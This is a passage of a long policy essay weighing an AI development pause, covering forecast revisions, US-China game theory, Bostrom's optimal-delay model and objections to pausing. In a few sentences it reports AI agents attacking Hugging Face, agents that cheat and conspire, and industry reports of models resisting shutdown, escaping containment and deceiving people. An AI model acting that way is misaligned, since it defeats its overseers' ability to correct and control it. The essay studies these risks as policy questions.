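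The new dates rely heavily on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies slow development, a late arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

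Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for publishing numbers, grading themselves and revising their forecasts in both directions as the evidence changed. But their dates have moved by years within a single year, so a government cannot safely plan a restriction around the latest forecast. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, now wants campaigners to concentrate on work that could produce a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. That is sensible if the November forecast is right, but it would neglect slower work, such as treaties, that would matter more if the forecast date moves later again.

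### The people who expected slow progress

AI 2027 was slightly too fast on most measures, but most other forecasts were too slow. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too slow. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks their six-month predictions usually came true within 6 to 18 months.

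| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
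| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would make this kind of progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He says he gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has doubled from 2 to 4 percent is more likely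 to later double from 10 to 20 than to rise from 10 to 12.

An older forecast went wrong in a similar way, because of one bad assumption. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to build transformative AI. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's verdict that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing power. But the forecast assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 4, while 200 percent multiplies it by 243.

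Some people who expected slow progress also opposed restrictions. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it was "GPT-5000". By 2023 chatbots could explain this. That year LeCun opposed the open letter calling for a pause, and he still argues that language models do not really understand the physical world. Marcus also doubted that progress would be fast, but he signed the letter.

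The failure of these forecasts weakens the argument that governments can wait because dangerous AI is decades away. It does not affect objections based on the cost of restrictions or on competition with China. The sceptics were right about the economy, where AI has so far had little visible effect on total output or jobs. Tests of what a model can do have been a poor guide to how quickly it changes the economy.

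### Amodei's change of view

Dario Amodei changed his position more than most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 but is necessary now. One of his two reasons is that AI progress has recently sped up because AI is helping to build its successors, and he fears this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control these systems.

The other is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

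Amodei says the question was always what people would do with the extra time gained by slowing development, and he doesn't say that he was wrong in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used that time for alignment.

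Amodei has a good point about experiments. Researchers can now study agents that actually cheat and conspire, which in 2023 they could mostly only imagine. But the 2023 letter also called for time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits, and neither task needed more capable models. Amodei's own plan now begins by letting outside evaluators into the companies. If evaluators had started in 2023, they might have had three years of practice before the summer of 2026.

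His claim about an extra year or two is also a forecast, and the AI Futures Project disagrees with it. Lifland writes that the project does not expect researchers to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence that soon, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Amodei gives dates for the botnet attack he fears, from March to September 2027, but he says only that it "could" become possible then, so he would not be proved wrong if no attack happened. He is even less specific about what would make him support a halt. In his November essay he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

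## Does competition make restraint irrational?

A government that thought superintelligence too dangerous to build might keep developing it for fear that a less careful rival would build it first. In American debates the rival is usually China. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the commission that advises Congress on relations with China, describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. If China will race whatever the United States does, holding back seems only to let China win. That conclusion depends on what each side would gain by racing and on whether China would race regardless.

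### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. On this view, two countries would both prefer slow, safe development to a race, but each would race anyway unless something like an enforceable treaty changed their incentives.

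Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each should go after the stag only if they expect the other to help. Neither gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, so the main difficulty is trust. Grace's 2022 game, in which each player did best by copying the other, works the same way.

In Carlsmith's example, a country believes there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first. It puts the risk at 60 percent if its rival builds first, because it considers the rival less careful. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 percent.

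To choose, the country also has to decide how much it would mind living in a world its rival led. Carlsmith gives no number for this, but it is easy to add one. Let extinction be worth 0, a world the country leads 1, and a world its rival leads *u*. If neither rushes, the two share influence, and that world is worth the average, (1 + *u*)/2. When the rival holds back, the country's options are then worth:

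- Rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Holding back: 0.9 × (1 + *u*)/2 = 0.45(1 + *u*)

Holding back is better if *u* is more than about 0.11, meaning the country thinks a world led by its rival would be more than about a ninth as good as one it led itself.

If the rival rushes, the answer changes. Holding back then leaves a 40 percent chance of surviving in the rival's world, worth 0.4*u*. Rushing and finishing first is worth 0.5, which is more even if the country likes the rival's world as much as its own. If both rush and each is equally likely to finish first, rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*u*, which is still more than 0.4*u*. With *u* at 0.5, the payoffs to the country are:

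| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Country holds back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

This is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for the country if it sees more than a 46 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Carlsmith warns that predictions about the other side can therefore be self-fulfilling, since two countries that each expect the other to race will both race.

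### When the answer changes

An important assumption behind the 10 percent figure is that going slowly makes AI much safer. The table shows how good the rival's world must be for restraint to be the better choice, again if the rival holds back.

| Risk if the country rushes | Risk if neither rushes | Restraint wins if *u* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.78 |
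| 10% | 2% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 50% | Never |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent or less can therefore accept all of Carlsmith's reasoning and still want to race, even if slowing down would remove most of the danger.

People also disagree about *u*. Grace suspects that any humans helped by a superintelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Friends of Grace have replied that a foreign government might be more foolish and make its mistakes permanent. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. If a country thought its rival's world would be as bad as extinction, *u* would be 0 and the country would rush even if its rival held back.

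Other changes favour restraint. Two rushed projects might fail independently, in which case humanity would survive only if both went well. In Carlsmith's example, that would reduce the chance of survival to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Joining the race would then be worse than staying out whenever *u* was above a third, even though the rival was already racing.

Grace found a similar result in a spreadsheet model that lets each side divide its effort between capabilities and safety. She assumed that misaligned AI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, that the rival spent nothing on safety, and that half the benefit of one side's safety work reached the other. The other country still did best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because its research brought the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and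 the result depends on the rival using the research.

A rival that doesn't believe in the danger is a much harder problem. Suppose its leaders think the risk is 1 percent whether or not anyone rushes. They will then rush whatever the other side does. If they expect to win, they will even refuse an agreement that binds both sides equally. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would welcome such an agreement.

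Leaders who doubt that AI could escape control may still have reasons to slow down. Carlsmith mentions the fear that one country will use AI to achieve military supremacy, or that others will go to war to prevent it. A sceptical government may find those dangers more persuasive than the risk of extinction.

### Would China race regardless?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements in which Chinese officials treat the danger as real. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang criticised "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That September, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that AI was trending towards recursive self-improvement, which might go beyond what people could anticipate or control. It also discussed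 industry reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment.

Some Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement. He helps lead China's AI safety institute, as does Andrew Yao, who has warned of "existential risks" from models that deceive people. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, have recently discussed human-level AI and safety evaluation in public.

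These statements are weak evidence about what China would do. MIRI, which wants a treaty, chose them because they were promising and does not compare them with China's conduct. None of the officials it quotes offers to slow Chinese development. A government would call for global rules whether it sincerely wanted a slowdown or only wanted more influence over the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that Beijing backed its safety institute mainly to take part in global discussions, and that Beijing's immediate priority was economic growth.

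Talks between the two governments have not gone much better. At their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans concentrated on misuse, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. Few people expected a serious accord when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a New York Times article by Volz and Metz (2026).

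China's conduct is more informative, but it is mixed. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. That suggests one company was not very careful, though American companies also had serious failures that month.

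On the other hand, the writer Dan Wang explains in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Beijing limits Chinese labs' use of American Nvidia chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to keep the best chips from its own labs, but one that expected a long contest and wanted to stop depending on its rival might.

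Even two willing governments might struggle to make a deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with the ability to test models, authority over national security, and access to top leaders. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who design treaties treat the signatories as abstract players. Its author keeps wondering how China's leaders would react to a proposal.

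What China would do remains quite uncertain, which is a reason to find out. Grace points out that if only the fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. The United States could equally make the offer. It would risk little by doing so, whereas it could lose its lead if it slowed down before China agreed.

### How large is the American lead?

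Estimates from 2026 range from about three to nine months:

- The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier.
- In September, Volz and Metz reported that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.
- In November, Wang put it at six to nine months.
- On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind.

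Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record, but a percentage does not show how long the gap would take to close. The gap may also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

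The American lead also varies by skill. When the British and American testers had models attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20, and Kimi K3 on none.

Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A country considering a pause would need to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

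China might need longer to catch up than the usual figures suggest. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and that Chinese engineers have stayed close partly through distillation. If American companies released no stronger models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to distil from and would have to make the next advances themselves, with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. So if the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down somewhat too, even without an agreement.

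### Spending the lead on safety

A country or company that is ahead can slow down until its rivals have nearly caught up, and use the time for safety research. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It needs no treaty, inspections or trust, and it does not put all AI development under one authority.

Its weakness is that the lead may be too short. Six to nine months is less than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks developers need, and far less than MIRI wants. Racing to gain a longer lead would also bring the dangerous systems closer. The American lead over China does not belong to any one company, either. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese company caught up.

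Regulation could solve the problem between American companies by holding them all to the same standard. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that, because governments regulate dangerous industries all the time. But if the country used up its lead over other countries by slowing down, it would have no lead left for a later slowdown.

### A coalition of democracies

In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies work together to get clearly ahead. As Carlsmith describes the plan, they would build quickly, protect their own supply of chips and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Aschenbrenner suggested something similar that year. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return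 for China accepting safety rules.

A coalition like this could impose restraint on a government that didn't believe in the danger. Amodei's comments were not mainly about safety, but Carlsmith thinks the coalition could use its power to enforce a slowdown.

But the coalition would first have to race to get that power. China might speed up in response, or attack before the coalition became too strong. If the coalition won, a few governments would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and Carlsmith says this worries him even when they are democracies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also compares its proposed treaty to a military coalition, but a defensive one. Its plan puts the United States and China on the same side from the start, so it avoids the race but depends on China agreeing.

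### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries might restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to give its owner dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Even a government that cared nothing about extinction would not want to lose its most expensive data centres. Another advantage, according to Carlsmith, is that the threat could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone negotiating it.

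He also thinks it looks dangerously unstable. It stops working if one country learns to protect its data centres, and each country has a strong reason to try. An attacker would also have to find the project in time and judge whether it was dangerous enough to attack. A new training algorithm is much harder to spot than a data centre. An attacker who missed or misjudged a project could start a war between nuclear powers over a harmless one, or let a dangerous one finish.

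Threats could be more useful for supporting an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. Each country would then know it could destroy the others' data centres if the agreement collapsed, which might help if inspections alone did not create enough trust.

### Demonstrating restraint

A country can also try to make its rival less afraid of losing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. They aim to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. This restraint applies to how AI is used and need not slow its development. In the game above, such assurances would also raise the value China gives to a world led by the United States. If that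 value rose from 0.05 to 0.3, holding back would become China's best reply when the United States held back.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why China might not believe such a promise. Powerful AI could make the United States strong enough to break its word with almost no consequences, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until then. American intentions could also change if voters elected different leaders or the same leaders found the new power tempting. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise of non-interference has the same problem, because the United States would make it just as China lost the means to enforce it.

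The United States could make a promise more believable by creating penalties for breaking it. For example, a president who made the promise in public would risk looking dishonest by breaking it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. They also discuss measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, some of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

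Complete reassurance may not be necessary. China cannot be sure that AI will ever give anyone such an advantage, or that the United States would get it first or would use it to destroy China's government. Given those doubts, even a modest increase in trust might prevent an attack. Patell and Guest compare this with the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

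## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, they would still have to decide for how long. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases, slow ageing and help prevent other catastrophes, so some of the people it could have saved would die during a delay. Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, takes this loss seriously. He began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research.

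Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction means 83 million expected deaths. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many people alive today as would die during that year.

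### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction, so his paper surprised some of his readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

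(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97 percent, but this limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 2.5 percent of people (one in 40) die of other causes. These are some of the best delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

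| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

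How fast the risk falls usually matters more than how high it starts. If it hardly falls, people gain almost nothing by waiting, even when the risk is 50 percent. If it falls very fast, they don't need to wait long. The longest worthwhile delays come when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for five years after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the first two periods, if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

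His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system, then pause briefly before they fully deploy it. In a version where the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best policy in the model is to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

If developers can test how dangerous the system is, choosing the launch date based on the results is better than fixing it in advance. In Bostrom's model with testing, developers launch early when a system keeps passing and late when it keeps failing. Testing moves the average launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and from 3.9 years to 5.1 in another. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

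### When to stop waiting

A simple rule explains most of these results. Let *R* be the risk that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and *h* the yearly background risk, which is the chance of dying from something else that safe superintelligence would have prevented. The rule assumes that life before success has little value compared with life after it, so only the chance of reaching success matters.

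Someone who launches today succeeds with probability 1 − *R*. Waiting a year improves that chance by however much *R* falls. But there is a probability *h* of dying during the year and losing the 1 − *R* chance that was already available. Waiting therefore pays while:

yearly fall in *R* > *h*(1 − *R*)

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the same two dangers for humanity as a whole. Binder found it surprisingly easy to get results in which accepting a risk of a few percent was rational. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

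Under this rule, the higher the starting risk *R*, the less risk has to fall each year to justify waiting, because someone who dies during the delay loses a smaller chance of success. Even when *R* is close to zero, the required fall is never more than *h*. If *h* is 0.75 percent, a fall of one percentage point a year is enough to justify waiting at any starting risk.

Suppose that *R* = 0.30*e*^(−*t*/5), where *t* is the number of years from now. The risk starts at 30 percent and falls each year by about 18 percent of its remaining value. These numbers are invented, but Carlsmith gives two estimates of *h*. The first, for individuals, is 0.75 percent a year, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The second, for civilisation as a whole, is his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, which is 0.1 percent a year, or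 roughly 10 percent over a century.

In the first year *R* falls by more than five percentage points, while waiting costs about half a point. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it, and eventually the gain no longer covers the cost:

| What *h* measures | *h* | Waiting pays for | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 5.0 years | 11% | 79% |
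| Individual deaths, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 10.6 years | 3.6% | 89% |
| Other existential catastrophes, Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 20.5 years | 0.5% | 97% |

Launching at once would give a 70 percent chance of success in every row. Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With *h* at 0.75 percent, a five-year delay raises the chance to 86 percent, and the next 5.6 years add only about three points. A 20-year delay also gives 86 percent. If the risk really fell this fast, a government that waited a decade too long would still do far better than one that launched at once.

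### What makes Bostrom's delays so short

Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year makes the largest difference in this example, and Carlsmith suspects it is much too high. Fewer than 1 percent of people now die each year because the world's population is fairly young, but the death rate of those alive today will rise as they age. The lower rate is more realistic for a delay of a few years and the higher one for a delay of several decades, so Bostrom's choice makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

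Assuming a 1,400-year lifespan also shortens the best delay. If success gave people 60 years instead, the best delay in the example would rise from about 5 years to 10.5 under Bostrom's full formula.

His later models add adjustments that partly cancel out. If the starting risk is 50 percent and 10 percent of it is removed each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year raises this to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life then count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the best delay drops to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before.

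Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. This would shorten the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a launch and may not live to see a later one. He rejects the view that people gain little from living past 70. That view would lengthen the delay, because it implies that a launch mainly endangers the young, who have not yet reached 70.

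### Does the risk fall during a pause?

Carlsmith argues that a delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile. He thinks this is quite easy, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". But the risk falls because of the work people do during the delay. If they only waited, no reduction in risk would offset the background deaths. Amodei similarly objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build the technology.

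If research is much more productive with advanced systems, a short pause should come late. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants careful companies to save their lead until the last moment and use it for alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. He admits that this is dangerous. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop exactly when they decide to, and that a pause now would make another one more likely later.

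The simple rule covers only the next year, so it can fail for a plan like MIRI's, where the benefit comes much later. Suppose the risk stays at 90 percent for 30 years while people work on enhancing human intelligence, and the enhanced researchers then cut it to 10 percent. Under the rule, we should launch now, because the risk isn't falling. But launching now has a 10 percent chance of success. Waiting 30 years raises that to 72 percent if *h* is 0.75 percent, or to about 43 percent with Bostrom's figure. The rule works only when progress is fastest at the start. Someone who accepts MIRI's assumptions can therefore support a delay of decades for the sake of people alive today.

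Carlsmith also warns advocates of restraint against the opposite mistake. Some of them talk as if a pause were worthwhile even when the risk is 1 percent or less, or want something like a formal proof of safety before ending one. If other dangers continue during the pause, waiting for proof could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### Do other dangers grow while people wait?

A pause would leave existing models in use, and they could make the world more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise considerably as AI spreads the relevant skills faster than defences improve. If that raised *h* for civilisation from 0.1 to 1 percent, the best delay in the example would fall from 20.5 years to 9.2. Bostrom also cites swarms of autonomous drones and the danger of a major war, and sees these risks as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. Carlsmith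 sees them as a reason to pause earlier, before those systems spread.

*h* should include only the danger that safe superintelligence would remove. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to help with other threats eventually, but thinks the first years after it is created could still be very dangerous. If so, a delay adds less danger than the rule suggests.

Better medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. A 50-year delay might then harm existing people no more than a delay of less than 10 years would today. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom should have included this possibility in his main analysis and given it a probability. Responding to similar suggestions, Bostrom said that progress on ageing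 has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. MIRI's halt would exempt narrow medical AI, so *h* could fall during the halt.

Other commenters suggested cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith points out that even a 50 percent chance of revival would at most halve the background risk. In the example, halving it would extend the best delay from 10.6 years to about 14. He thinks the real chance of revival is much lower than 50 percent.

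### Should future generations count?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. In 2003 he argued that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angry about the new paper's narrower focus. Häggström thinks Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies, but politicians may treat the result as advice.

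In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and argues that governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are no future people. The critic is right about that difference, because many people want humanity to continue even if they would not make large sacrifices for distant generations.

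Counting future people still does not justify an unlimited delay, because another catastrophe could end civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent each year, civilisation would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. This is why the recommended delay in the example is 20.5 years and not millions. Carlsmith, who gives future generations a lot of weight, concludes that an ideally coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years.

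People also disagree about how bad it would be never to build advanced AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and fears that investment would not recover after a pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely and that stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much. The simple rule cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that ordinary life counts for almost nothing. Someone who thinks another few centuries of ordinary human life would be very valuable should accept much less risk.

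A bad launch could also be worse than death. One LessWrong commenter fears that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a failure were twice as bad as death, the best delay for individuals in the example would be about 3.5 years longer.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent, although patients normally decide whether to have surgery and a launch would put everyone on Earth at risk. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population. The 2025 superintelligence statement similarly called for strong public support.

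Häggström also doubts that people want what the life-expectancy model implies they should. He guesses that few would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Carlsmith similarly observes that most people clearly don't behave as if they were obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, though they should be if Bostrom had described their interests correctly.

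A delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might accept a 30 percent risk from a launch that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and a majority vote could overrule either of them. But a delay leaves sick people with an illness they already have, whereas a launch exposes everyone to a new danger that other people created. Bostrom counts a death from either cause as an equal loss, so anyone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them has a reason to wait longer than his model implies.

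## Could a pause make things worse?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe oppose a pause because they expect it to make one more likely. They set out most of their reasons in September 2023, six months after the open letter, in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good.

Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous. But as Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find anyone to defend the letter's six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. Some wanted a longer pause, or a later one. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted regulators who could ban dangerous models, and a pause until those regulators were ready. The AI researcher Nora Belrose wanted no pause.

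Manheim concluded afterwards that the two sides mostly disagreed about predictions and not about values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Events since 2023 should therefore have changed how convincing the objections are, and some have changed much more than others:

| Objection | Pauses it counts against most | Since 2023 |
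|---|---|---|
| Six months is too short to matter | Short ones | Weaker |
| Chips and ideas pile up, so AI jumps ahead afterwards | Badly designed ones that ignore chips and end suddenly | Stronger |
| Careful developers fall behind | Those by one company or one country | Somewhat weaker |
| Research moves abroad or into hiding | National ones, and long international ones | Weaker for a pause of a few months |
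| Researchers lack capable models to study | Any pause, especially an early one | Much weaker |
| Whoever enforces the pause becomes too powerful | Long worldwide ones | Little changed |
| The public turns against AI safety | Badly designed ones | Mixed |
| Investment never recovers | Any pause, especially a long one | Somewhat weaker |

The first objection is that a six-month pause might delay nothing, because in 2023 most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Progress is faster now. If Anthropic is advancing at twice the historical rate, as METR estimated in November 2026, six months without progress would hold back about as much as a full year would have before.

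### What builds up while training stops

An overhang is unused computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. A ban on large training runs would not stop companies from buying chips. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that this jump could be worse than steady progress. Like Mechanize, she expects people to correct faults as they appear if progress is gradual. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden advances.

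Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. Suppose developers own chips that provide 1 unit of computing power, and each year they spend as much again as those chips cost. Their purchases add 1.3 units in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The table shows the computing power they could put into training at the end of each year, if training stops for three years:

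| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
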